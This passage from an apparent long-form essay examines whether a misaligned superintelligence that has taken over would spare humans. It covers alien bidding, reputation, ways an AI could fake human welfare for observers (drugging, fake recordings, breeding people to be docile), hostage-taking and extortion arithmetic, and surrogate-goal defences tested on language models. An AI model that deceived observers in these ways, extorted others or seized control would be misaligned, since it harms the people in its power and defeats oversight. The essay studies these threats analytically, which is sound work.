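Suppose a kind civilisation offers 50 stars if people live freely, and three curious ones offer 20 stars each for a habitat where they can run experiments. The AI can't do both with the same people, so it builds the habitat and collects 60 stars. Now suppose the three curious civilisations only want to watch, and each offers 20 stars to watch people in a managed habitat or 15 to watch free people. The AI gets 95 stars by leaving people free and installing cameras. To secure people's freedom, the kind civilisation has to cover the drop in the curious civilisations' offers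 when people live freely, which is 60 stars in the first case and 15 in the second.

Kind bidders may also each wait for another to make the offer, because a civilisation that is glad humans are free will be just as glad if somebody else paid for their freedom. Curious bidders don't have this problem, because the AI can turn away visitors who haven't paid.

### Humans as a reference

*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, a post that answers a passage in the same book supplement, suggests that a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) might keep its creators alive because other civilisations that care about its character could one day find out how it had treated them.

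The argument uses the "grabby aliens" model of the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues. They propose that some civilisations expand very fast, and that we see none because they are rare and began too recently for their light to have reached us. In this model, humanity is early, and others may appear within hundreds of millions of years. The argument requires only that the AI be unsure whether such aliens exist.

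An AI whose creators are flourishing can point to them as evidence that it restrains itself, plans far ahead and tolerates weaker agents. If it has killed them, agents it meets may take it for a ruthless maximiser and attack it, or exclude it from coalitions and agreements to share resources. Some of these agents may be AIs aligned with their own creators and inclined to punish it. Killing is also irreversible, so an AI that doesn't yet know what norms those agents hold has a reason to wait.

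According to the post, humans may not matter in such dealings. Australia has objected to Japanese whaling and to the treatment of live-export animals in Indonesian slaughterhouses, but its relations with both countries depend mostly on other things. The post also deliberately leaves "preserve" undefined, so preserved humans might thrive with real autonomy or live in conditions that we would not think worth living in.

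The strength of the incentive depends partly on how the AI makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, the AI spares humans if it expects aliens to see them and treat it better as a result. The post considers this the weakest case, since such an AI would drop humans once they stopped being useful. That seems too harsh, because influencing aliens who see the humans is an ordinary causal effect, and the AI needs no unusual theory to value it. But the AI would lose this reason to spare humans once it had secured its alliances or concluded that there were no aliens to meet.

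Evidential decision theory recommends the act that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had performed. The AI might regard sparing humans as a sign that it is the sort that gets on with its neighbours and survives, or killing them as a sign that it is an efficient winner. The theory alone doesn't determine which is better news.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that uses the same decision procedure. If AIs elsewhere reason the same way, an AI that spares its creators is in effect choosing for all of them to spare theirs. According to the post, this is the strongest incentive to spare humans. But a paperclip maker has no obvious reason to want alien AIs to spare their creators. It gains only if the shared policy also covers cases where it is the weaker party, such as an encounter with an older and more powerful AI.

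For such a bargain to work, the other AIs must also resemble this one closely enough. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a March 2026 post, examines Bostrom's idea that advanced civilisations might share norms that we and our AIs should follow. It notes that cooperation based on similarity should be proportional to how similar the agents are, and it lists several debatable premises that the bargain needs. One is that an AI would see its treatment of its creators as evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere.

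### Why cheap kindness proves little

Sparing humans is a poor signal of an AI's good conduct because it takes so few of the AI's resources. An AI that planned to betray its new allies would still give up a billionth of reachable resources, Greenblatt's figure for preserving the Earth, to earn a good name if it expected to gain more from the betrayal.

Suppose aliens think that an unknown AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or treacherous. Trustworthy AIs always spare their creators, while treacherous ones do so 90% of the time because it is such an easy disguise. If the aliens meet an AI whose creators are alive, they should raise their confidence that it is trustworthy from 50% to only about 53%. If its creators are dead, they can be certain that it is treacherous. A misaligned AI that might meet such aliens therefore has a reason to avoid looking as if it killed humans, but little reason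 to do anything more for them.

Much greater generosity would be better evidence. The post cites a 2023 suggestion by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that AIs might agree to share resources with humans on a cosmic scale. If an AI gave humans 1% of everything it could reach, a treacherous AI would match that gift only if it hoped to gain more than 1% by cheating. But the gift is ten million times Greenblatt's upper limit on the resources needed to preserve the Earth. An AI indifferent to humans would give that much only if a good reputation were worth it, and it could take the gift back once it no longer needed the reputation, because humans would be unable to stop it.

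### What an observer could check

The post quotes a friend of its author who wondered whether humans might end up "nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras". (Nerve-stapling is a science-fiction term for forcibly making people docile.) Observers want to know whether people's lives are going well, but they see only signs of it, such as healthy bodies, busy streets and people who say they are content. An AI can produce all of these signs without giving anyone a good life, by drugging people, rewiring them to enjoy confinement, or killing them and sending out fake recordings. If it wants only the reward, it will choose whichever method uses the fewest resources for an acceptable risk of discovery.

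Observers as clever as the AI will foresee that it would fake human happiness, and will stop giving it credit for smiling humans. An indifferent AI then gains nothing even by faking it, so it will use the humans' atoms for something else. If the observers were easy to fool, the AI would have a reason to keep some people alive and smiling.

Matolcsi's simulators would not have this problem, because they can see everything that happens in their simulated world, but distant aliens could see much less. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that civilisations may be able to agree only on conduct they can verify where their territories meet, since neither can easily check what happens deep inside the other's.

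Aliens would also see Earth only as it was in the past. Suppose the AI's probes meet another civilisation 25 million light years from Earth, as they might in the world of *AI 2027*. If the probes travelled at 99% of the speed of light, the light arriving with them would have left Earth about 250,000 years after they did. With good enough telescopes, the aliens could tell whether sunlight was still falling on a green planet, but not whether anybody there was happy. They would have only the AI's account of the 25 million years of human history since that light left Earth.

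*Epistle to the Successor* (Kanad Chakrabarti, 2025), an open letter to future AIs, suggests that aliens might be able to tell surviving humans from ones the AI had created after exterminating the originals. The aliens may have picked up the electromagnetic signals that humans have been sending from Earth for decades, or may already be watching Earth. The AI can't call back signals that left before it took over, but they would be extremely faint after 25 million light years, and the AI could use its own recordings of the same broadcasts to make its replacements more convincing.

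Visitors who examined people in person would learn more, and could probably find a drug or an implant, because a human brain is far simpler than a superintelligence. But the AI wouldn't need either if it had enough time. It could let people who praised it have more children than people who complained, as farmers breed cattle to be calm. After a million generations, humans might be sincerely content with lives that nobody today would accept, and nothing in their brains would look like tampering. This would satisfy a visitor who wanted only happy humans, but one looking for proof of restraint ought to be alarmed, because the AI would have been interfering all along.

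Decent treatment might still be easier than elaborate control. *Living with AGI* describes a scenario called Eden 2.0, in which humans survive only as tightly managed pets or biological insurance. Its author later accepted that completely suppressing reproduction and engineering happiness in oversimplified ways might create more problems than they solve. Many people are fairly content without surgery if they have food, company and something to do, so the AI has some reason to make them comfortable. It has less reason to make them free, because some free people would tell visitors that they wanted control of Earth back.

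### Inspectors and open minds

*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* offers one reply to the checking problem, though its author doesn't consider the reply strong. An AI that really had looked after its creators would want others to know, so it might welcome observers and make durable records.

This reply is stronger than its author acknowledges. If honest AIs invite inspection, an AI that refuses it looks guilty. Observers could then ask to station inspectors on Earth permanently, with the right to speak to anyone in private, rather than rely on people's smiles. People would be much safer under such an agreement than before it.

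The AI has to decide what to do with humans millions of years before inspectors can arrive, and until then it keeps all the records. It might kill nearly everyone, give a few thousand people excellent lives, and show the survivors to the inspectors as a typical town. It will be deterred only if it expects that inspectors will eventually come and be able to work out what happened to everyone else.

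AIs may also have better ways to judge one another. In the passage the post responds to, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it plans to steal. AIs might redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or two of them might jointly oversee building a third that represents both. The post concedes that if this works, much of the uncertainty behind its argument disappears. If an AI found that another AI did not care what happened to creators, it would have less reason to keep its own.

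The author answers that an AI exposes its abilities, goals and weaknesses if it lets a stranger inspect its mind. The stranger may be more advanced, and may appear trustworthy while hiding what it wants. Humans who are alive and well would be evidence of good conduct that doesn't require either side to let the other inspect its mind.

This answer is open to the objection that an AI able to deceive a peer about its own mind could probably also deceive it about the welfare of some humans. It also doesn't rule out the jointly built AI, which each side might be able to supervise without exposing all of itself. Preserved humans are valuable as evidence only if AIs cannot verify one another's intentions but can verify how others treat their creators. This is possible, since humans are much easier to examine, but it means the argument applies only in a narrow range of cases.

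### Letters to a future AI

Several people have put such arguments directly to a future AI. Besides Nelson's and Turchin's messages, there is a letter in the preface to a 2009 book by J. Storrs Hall, and a 2023 appeal by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. Chakrabarti's letter updates the 2023 appeal. He hopes the letter will end up in training data and that people, and perhaps eventually AIs, will keep improving it, though he says the attempt is probably quixotic.

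Chakrabarti asks the AI not to "Replace" humans, by which he means killing or enslaving them, making them suffer materially more than people ordinarily do, or materially altering the ecological conditions they need to survive. Under this definition, an AI could control the future of the accessible universe without replacing anyone, as long as it did so without much risk of these harms. He admits the definition is vague and inconsistent, and relies on the AI to understand what he means. For example, it is unclear whether the definition would rule out making people permanently content with whatever they had.

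Matolcsi wants at least a billion years of freedom on Earth, while Chakrabarti seeks only a deferral, perhaps for hundreds of years. He asks the AI to consult a reasonably large number of reflective humans before it acts and to have the best possible reasons for whatever it does. If the AI is still determined to destroy the biosphere, he asks it to make sure first that it can restore what it destroys. He also invites it to argue for and against "benevolent artificial anti-natalism", the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's term for the idea that a kind superintelligence might conclude that it would be better if beings like us did not exist.

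In the letter, Chakrabarti suggests that the variety of things humans create could be an "exquisite ornament" for the AI to show to aliens, and that the AI could display the Earth as a garden alongside its planet-sized machines. He also says that by treating humans well, the AI may signal that others can trust it. These are reasons to keep the planet attractive and its people presentable, but they give the AI little reason to consult anyone, since it can maintain an exhibit without asking the people in it what they want.

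He also describes an audience that the AI would create itself, the agents it sends far away. Because nothing travels faster than light, the AI can't closely supervise these agents, and their goals may drift from its own. By sparing humanity, it could help establish a norm against eliminating one's creators, which might one day protect it from them. The agents could know from the start what had happened on Earth, so they would be harder to fool than aliens. But if the surviving humans were drugged or captive, the agents might conclude that they may do anything to their creator except kill it.

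*What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early tests that offer a little evidence on how AIs respond to writing about distant observers. Language models received a constitution, a written set of principles to follow, and then chose between courses of action in 30 moral scenarios. One version assumed a 10% chance that a cosmic host with its own norms exists, and another assumed 90%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer, and under the 90% version it more often chose what the host would supposedly want. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally favoured reducing suffering.

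The test used instructions given directly to a model, whereas an appeal like Chakrabarti's would be a few pages among trillions of words of training data. Still, the test suggests that such appeals carry a risk. The 90% version gave human welfare much less weight than the 10% version, as intended. An AI that becomes convinced that powerful strangers are watching may try harder to please them, and the people writing to it don't know whether those strangers would be pleased to find humans alive.

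## Preserved humans used as hostages

A civilisation that would give up stars to see humans treated well would probably give up more to stop someone from torturing them. So an AI that holds humans, as stored scans or living people, may get more by threatening to hurt them than by offering to treat them kindly. In that case, the captives would be better off if no other civilisation cared about them.

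Greenblatt raises this possibility in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He finds it unclear why anyone would want to kill a powerless group of humans or do something equally bad to them, but suggests threats as one possible reason. The threat could come from the AI that holds the humans, or from another system that pays it to carry the threat out. He thinks either would probably lead to "worse than death outcomes". An AI with no interest in extortion could therefore still carry out threats for somebody else, or sell them the scans.

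### What a threat could earn

Suppose an AI has stored scans of people. A distant civilisation would give up 10 units of resources to have these people given good lives rather than left in storage, and 100 units to have them left in storage rather than tortured. Running the scans would take 1 unit of the AI's own resources, whether it treated the people well or badly.

The AI could offer to give them good lives for 9 units. The buyer would come out 1 ahead and the AI 8 ahead. Or it could demand 90 units for not torturing them. A buyer who pays this gets nothing it wouldn't have had if the AI had left it alone. If the buyer refuses and the AI goes through with the torture, the AI loses 1 unit. With q as the chance that the buyer pays, the threat earns more than the sale if

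90q − (1 − q) > 8,

which holds whenever q is above about 10%. Threatening beats doing nothing if q is above 1.1%.

These numbers depend on how much the buyer wants to prevent torture. A historian who only wants to watch early humans might object to torture mainly because it spoils the data, so an AI couldn't extort much from such a buyer. It would gain the most by threatening the buyers who might have rescued people.

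Digital hostages are harder to free than ordinary ones, because an AI that has kept a copy can demand the same ransom again the next day. Someone sensible would pay much less for their release unless the AI had bound itself never to repeat the threat.

### Telling trade from extortion

One way to tell trade from extortion is to ask what the AI would have done if the buyer had not existed. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) similarly describes a threat as a harmful action that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. In the example, the AI would have left the scans in storage. Its offer of good lives is trade because the scanned people would be better off than in storage, while its demand backed by torture is extortion because they would be worse off.

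Under the test, an AI that is about to burn the biosphere for fuel and asks for a payment to spare the people is offering a trade, although it sounds like a kidnapper, because it would have killed them even if nobody had been there to pay.

An AI that made scans of people only in the hope of selling them, and now threatens to delete them, is harder to classify. If this particular buyer had not existed, the AI would probably have kept the scans for the next one, since storing them takes almost no resources, so the demand looks like extortion. If no buyer could ever have existed, the AI would never have scanned anyone, and deletion would only return things to that state, with no scans. The classification depends on which of these two cases we use for comparison.

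Suppose the AI runs painful experiments on uploaded humans to learn how evolved minds bargain. If it would run them even without a buyer, then a buyer who pays it to stop is making an ordinary trade. But an AI that expects such buyers has a reason to start experiments it doesn't need, or to make them more painful, so that it can charge for stopping. The buyer would see the same experiments in both cases.

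Matolcsi's offer has the same baseline problem as Nelson's promise to switch off the rogue's copy. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he denies making a threat. His denial is convincing if the AI wants planets, but less so if it wants only to survive, because he would usually switch off such an AI if it harmed people needlessly.

### Whether the buyer would believe it

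*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) explains why a single threat between rational agents should fail. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat uses up resources and can no longer change the target's mind. The target foresees this and refuses, so the threatener has no reason to make the threat.

Clifton then gives several ways around this. An agent that makes many threats can build a reputation by carrying them out. It can also commit itself in advance by removing its option to back down. Or it may not be rational in this sense. People often turn down an unfair share of a sum of money, even though taking it would make them richer, and AIs that learned to bargain among other agents might pick up similar habits.

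The buyer also needs a way to find out what happens to the hostages. If the buyer can't see them, the AI would do best to bluff, since pretending to torture people takes fewer resources than torturing them, and a buyer who realises this may ignore the threat. Inspection makes real suffering more useful to the AI, because the inspectors and open records that might protect humans on display would also let an extortionist prove that it keeps its word.

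### A decoy for threats

The best-known remedy is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016 while at the centre, which studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. Tobias Baumann named the idea in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. His example is the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.

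A kind civilisation that feared for stored humans might use it like this:

1. It picks something harmless that hardly ever happens by itself, such as the sphere.
2. It builds an agent to bargain on its behalf, and makes the agent mind the sphere as much as it minds the torture of the hostages.
3. It lets the AI that holds the hostages verify this, and makes sure that the sphere is slightly cheaper to threaten.
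4. The AI threatens to make the sphere. The bargaining agent gives in exactly as often as it would have done to a threat of torture.
5. If the agent refuses, the AI makes a platinum sphere and nobody gets hurt.

Clifton illustrates the effect with payoffs, given here in terms of hostages. If the AI makes no threat, both sides get 0.

| | AI threatens torture | AI threatens to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
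| Agent gives in | civilisation −5, AI +5 | civilisation −5, AI +5 |
| Agent refuses, AI carries out the threat | civilisation −10, AI −2 | civilisation 0, AI −1.9 |

The AI does at least as well by threatening the sphere, so it has no reason to threaten the people. If the agent gives in half the time, the civilisation's average loss falls from 7.5 to 2.5. The civilisation still pays ransoms, which the method was not meant to prevent.

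Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, rejected it. His Arbital article on AI design, *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, uses a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it as the decoy. He argues that a clever agent would notice that people would produce the paper only because the agent minds it, and would delete the goal of avoiding it from its successors. Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself to keeping the goal, for example by also caring about not changing its goals again. He adds that an agent that chooses whole policies in advance would act as if it had the goal without needing to modify itself. Clifton points out that the agent may protect its decoy with a second decoy, and that one with a third, each a little easier to threaten than the last, and end up giving away far more than before.

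A decoy may also fail when several parties care about the same hostage, a problem Baumann illustrates with a family. If Alice adopts a decoy, a criminal may still prefer to threaten her life, because that frightens all her relatives at once. Similarly, an AI can use one tortured population against every compassionate civilisation it meets, while a threat to build a sphere frightens only the civilisation that chose spheres as its decoy. To remove this advantage, the civilisations would need to choose matching decoys, perhaps without ever having been in contact.

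Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They used 101 scenarios, mostly generated with GPT-4 and then corrected by hand, in which someone threatens the person the model represents. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the decoy version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

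Instructing the model worked badly, and training it on examples worked best. A three-step method came a close second. In it, the model detects a decoy threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention decoys. This method also had the fewest side effects, changing the model's behaviour by at most 1 to 5% in 1,216 other situations involving burning money, compared with about 9% for training. The models, among them GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date, and none of them faced an opponent free to choose what to threaten. The experiments show that an agent can learn to treat a decoy like an ordinary threat, which is only the second step of the plan.

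### Bargains that don't depend on who would have won

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

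The players agree to write down their moves instead of making them, and to turn the result into real actions and side payments that move every payoff halfway to 5. If both dare, each player now gets −2 instead of −9, and a player who swerves while the other dares gets 3 instead of 1. Because every payoff moves halfway to the same number, each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. They don't have to agree on who would have backed down, which is usually what they are fighting about.

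An AI and a kind civilisation might agree that a refused demand will lead to something less terrible than torture, but the AI might refuse to make such an agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a 2026 post on why an agent might opt out. One obstacle is that each side may be tempted to demand more, because a failed negotiation would be less disastrous.

### Whether refusing to pay is enough

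The best reason for optimism is that if capable agents ignore threats, as Soares expects, hostages are useless and an indifferent AI won't bother to take any. A civilisation advanced enough to offer stars for human lives has probably thought about extortion, and may be able to prove that it will never give in. Taking hostages could also hurt the AI's own interests, because anyone looking for signs that it treats weaker creatures decently would find the opposite. If it suspects that it is in a simulation, it should also expect human-friendly simulators to object to torture at least as much as to killing.

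The weakness of refusing to pay is that nearly everyone has to do it. In the first example, an AI that can't tell which buyers would pay needs only one in 91 to pay in order to break even. If it can tell, it will threaten only those who would pay, and will torture people only when it has misjudged someone. A civilisation whose members vote on each ransom might intend to refuse and then change its mind when it sees the hostages.

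Both sides may also commit too early. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something they both want. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the two demands are incompatible. An AI could likewise bind itself to carry out its threat while a buyer many light years away is binding itself to refuse. Each policy makes sense if the other side learns of it in time, but together they lead to the hostages being tortured, which neither side wanted.

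An AI that expects more buyers may carry out a threat to protect its reputation. If torturing people once takes 1 unit and raises the chance of a later 90-unit ransom by two percentage points, the AI gains 1.8 units on average, or 0.8 after subtracting the unit it used. Baumann also warns that firm refusal might provoke punishment of the hostages, meant to discourage others from adopting the same policy. He doesn't regard this as decisive, but suggests putting a decoy in place before trying anything that makes threateners worse off.

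We also can't assume that every buyer will be rational about threats. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some language models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. One such threat was to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. These results are weak evidence about a mature civilisation, but they show that an agent can be very capable in other ways and still be easy to extort.

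### Outcomes worse than extinction

Nobody has a well-founded probability that an AI would take preserved humans hostage. The case rests on theory, specifically simple games and guesses about hypothetical buyers. Greenblatt gives about an 8% chance that an AI's active motives to kill or harm humans lead to many deaths, and a 4% chance that they lead to extinction. These figures also cover motives unrelated to threats, such as odd preferences about humans picked up in training, and he gives no separate figure for hostage-taking.

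Yudkowsky's article uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for outcomes worse than a quick death for everyone followed by a universe of paperclips. He thinks few goals would lead to such outcomes, because an AI would have to single out the things people hate most, and most simple goals would merely kill us. Extortion gives an otherwise indifferent AI a reason to look for those things, and it could use people's brain scans to find them by experiment.

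He would prefer early AIs not to contain a full description of human values, and suggests that their trainers could give death and everything worse than death the same label. A bargaining agent trained this way would be hard to blackmail with threats of torture, since it would regard torture as no worse than deletion. But as a reader of the article points out, such an AI wouldn't care which of the two happened. It would therefore be poor at rescuing people who were being tortured for other reasons.

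The possibility of torture also affects whether preservation is good for the people preserved. If they share the buyer's values, then compared with never waking up, a good life is worth 10 to them and torture is worth −100. Being stored is then worse than dying if the chance of torture is more than a tenth of the chance of a good life. For example, a 5% chance of rescue by kind aliens would not make up for a 1% chance of being captured by someone who wanted to blackmail those aliens.

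## Ordinary lives without power over the future

Suppose a misaligned AI takes over with little bloodshed, and nobody stores the survivors, exhibits them or holds them to ransom. Most people live comfortably on Earth, or in one or two solar systems. They raise families, run their own towns and get better medicine than anyone has today, but they never again decide anything the AI cares about. This is called disempowerment because humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future, however well people live.

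Some people who expect worse still take this outcome seriously. Nearly everyone dies in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, but one of its writers later told a reader that AIs like the story's could quite plausibly keep almost everyone alive, and might give them decent but very weird lives. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov thinks humanity will probably end up disempowered if AI development stays on its present course.

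Both expect the AI to care about humans at least slightly. But an AI that spares people only for a reward will keep them comfortable only if whoever rewards it can tell whether they are comfortable and rewards it for that. Suppose someone offers such a reward.

### Whether one star is close to nothing

After MIRI published its communications strategy in 2024, readers argued in the comments about the claim that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. One critic said that reasonable people would question the claim, and that MIRI didn't seem to want to defend it against the best objections. Kaj Sotala, who has written about the risks of superintelligence, replied that most reasonable people would think it nitpicking to point out that some humans might survive as brain scans exposed to arbitrary cruelties, because they would consider that equivalent to everyone being killed, or worse.

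Habryka disagreed, saying Greenblatt had instead argued that humans might well get a solar system or two, since an AI would hardly notice the loss, and have decent lives there. Greenblatt confirmed this, but added that violent conflict and other terrible outcomes for people now alive were still reasonably likely.

Someone then called even keeping the solar system an "utter loss scenario", because humanity would have lost all but about one part in 10²³ of the resources that could support life, fun and goodness. If 2 × 10²¹ stars are in reach, one star is about fifty times that fraction, which is still far too little to change the argument. Another participant was less confident. "All the stars explode" and "Earth explodes" felt very different to them, and they didn't trust their own grasp of morality enough to dismiss the difference.

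People feel this way because eight billion people would die if the Earth exploded, whereas nobody is known to live near the other stars. The arithmetic counts people who could one day exist there. The conclusion that nearly everything is lost assumes that failing to create those people is the same kind of loss as killing people who already exist, and many people don't believe that.

Part of the disagreement was about what the public would think. One reader suspected that Habryka and Sotala meant different people by "reasonable". Habryka might have meant people who work hard to find out what is true, and Sotala an average, fairly smart member of society. This reader thought the difference between the outcomes mattered but that the average person wouldn't see it. Someone else expected the average person to be much more alarmed by brain scans on a hard drive than by normal lives under some AI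 surveillance, and not necessarily for bad reasons.

Both could be right. Someone might consider cruelly treated scans no better than death and still care a great deal about whether they and their children could go on living at home. But nobody in the exchange had evidence from ordinary people.

### What a small poll found

In December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to pick the mildest outcome they would still call doom. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) The options ranged from a catastrophe of suffering to a world in which everyone is much richer but less equal. In between were a thousand people living forever on a space station and an AI that takes control after a catastrophe kills about 10% of humanity.

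Two of the milder options closely match the comfortable case. In both, an AI takes control without bloodshed, prevents humans from building a rival or settling space, and makes their lives much better very quickly. In one option it does this through a surveillance state, and in the other with little interference.

About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. This is surprising because many of the forum's readers care about the very long-term future. One respondent who did count it as doom said that even the light-touch version would greatly reduce the expected value of that future. But 21 volunteers are far too few to settle the matter, and their answers don't show what the average person would say.

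The median respondent gave a 15% chance that AGI would cause mass loss of life, and a 15% chance that it would disempower humanity without doing so. Someone who holds both views would report a 15% probability of doom if the definition covers only mass loss of life, and 30% if it also covers disempowerment.

### Lives worth living

If what matters is how well people's lives go, the comfortable Earth is a success. One respondent to the poll was willing to accept an 80% chance of doom, most of it mild disempowerment, partly because the AI would probably help end poverty, factory farming and ageing.

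Some philosophers hold that human extinction is bad only because the people alive at the time suffer or die early. On this view, a bloodless takeover that leaves people comfortable avoids everything that makes extinction bad. Others, who think it is also good for more happy people to exist, have even more reason to welcome this outcome. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, there could be at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, more than a million times the number alive now.

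The people living those lives might feel bored or humiliated knowing that the AI had already discovered anything they could hope to discover. This would be a loss for a few ambitious people. But most people now alive will never make a scientific discovery or influence history, and they don't usually conclude that their lives are not worth living.

### Living by permission

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control, humans would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, might become their pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that becoming pets would be a disaster even if the owner were kind. He relies on republicanism, a political tradition in which people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over them.

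The tradition's best-known living defender is Philip Pettit. In the Prospect interview *Just freedom*, he calls it a solid intuition that you can't be free if you live under another person's thumb, even if that person is really nice to you. Sparrow uses Pettit's definition, in which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not it ever does.

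Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker has latitude without liberty, because they speak by permission. He adds that people can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who later learns that another agent could have interfered in their basic choices also learns that they were not fully free at the time. Residents of a comfortable Earth might never learn that an AI ruled them, but on this view they would still be unfree.

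The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a colony whose imperial rulers mostly leave it alone. The colonists rebel and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. It seems wrong to say they are now less free, as they would be if freedom were just the absence of interference. An AI that lets people run their own towns is like the neglectful empire. The same entry describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so avoids trouble. This makes him better off but no freer, and the same would be true of people who learned how to satisfy the AI or whoever rewards it for sparing them.

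Matolcsi's offer requires the AI to bind itself, but this might not make people free. Sparrow thinks they would not be free even if the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, because it could still do so if it wanted to. It would have to be unable to act against human interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also worries that fixing the AI's motives would make it more dangerous if its idea of people's interests differed from their own.

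Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think that power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. A permanent rule adopted by a young AI might meet this condition, if it held and people knew about it. Others take the democratic view that the people affected must control the power themselves. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob doesn't dominate her by refusing to return it sooner, because she made the rule. The people on a spared Earth would not have written the AI's rule and could not change it, so on the democratic view they would still be dominated.

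Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that if Sparrow is right, we should also hope that God doesn't exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in our lives in ways we don't control. Luck imagines two futures in which humans grow decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one, their AI cannot act against their interests, and they carry out the plan. In the other, the AI can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better even though the AI dominates people there. He compares such an AI to parents, who also have power over their children that the children don't control. He thinks we should want as much freedom as we can have under a ruler that interferes only when this is right.

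This is a good reply to Sparrow's claim about friendly AI, but it depends on the ruler's reasons for interfering. An AI that spares humans for a reward would stop the massacre if whoever offered the reward wanted the aliens alive, and might help with it if they wanted the aliens dead. Luck is not very confident that even a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in his paper, raises a different objection. Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or being placed below another person in a social hierarchy. He holds that only individual, natural persons who have a genuine relationship with each other can be superior or inferior in this sense. It seems to follow that an AI could have complete power over people without subordinating any of them. This may be why some readers find talk of slavery exaggerated. An AI that never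 appears or asks for respect would humiliate people less than a human master does, although it would give them no more say in what happened to them.

### The future that humanity would lose

Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That potential is everything humanity could have gone on to achieve, so people can survive the catastrophe and live well after it. Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that humans might gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that losing it permanently would be an existential catastrophe even without a sudden seizure of power.

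Bostrom's definition covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. One of his categories is flawed realization, in which a civilisation develops nearly all possible technology but can achieve only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and nobody can feasibly put this right later.

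A comfortable Earth can be dismal in this technical sense. Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life for the accessible universe, or about 10³² lives of a hundred years each. The 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth are one part in 10¹⁶ of that. If future minds run mostly on computers, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives, and Earth's share falls to one part in 10³⁶.

Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history, which might otherwise last another billion years on Earth. An AI that spared the Earth would avoid the loss Parfit described. But by the same reasoning, humanity would lose even more if it kept the Earth but could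 never use the rest of the accessible universe.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that humanity should therefore be willing to wait perhaps a thousand years before building its successors. At Ord's rate of loss, a thousand-year delay would lose about one part in five million of the resources humanity could reach. Building a misaligned AI now and receiving one star from it would lose nearly all of them. He thinks the main remaining reason to hurry is to improve the health and extend the lives of people alive today.

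Those people could also lose personally. Bostrom points out that if medicine or uploading ended ageing, how much life someone could have would depend on how much matter and energy they controlled. Nesov adds that people with only one star could never grow to match the strongest AIs, and that their lives would eventually be cut short as resources ran out, long after the stars had burned out. People who hope to live for trillions of years may lose almost everything this way, though anyone who wants just ninety good years loses nothing.

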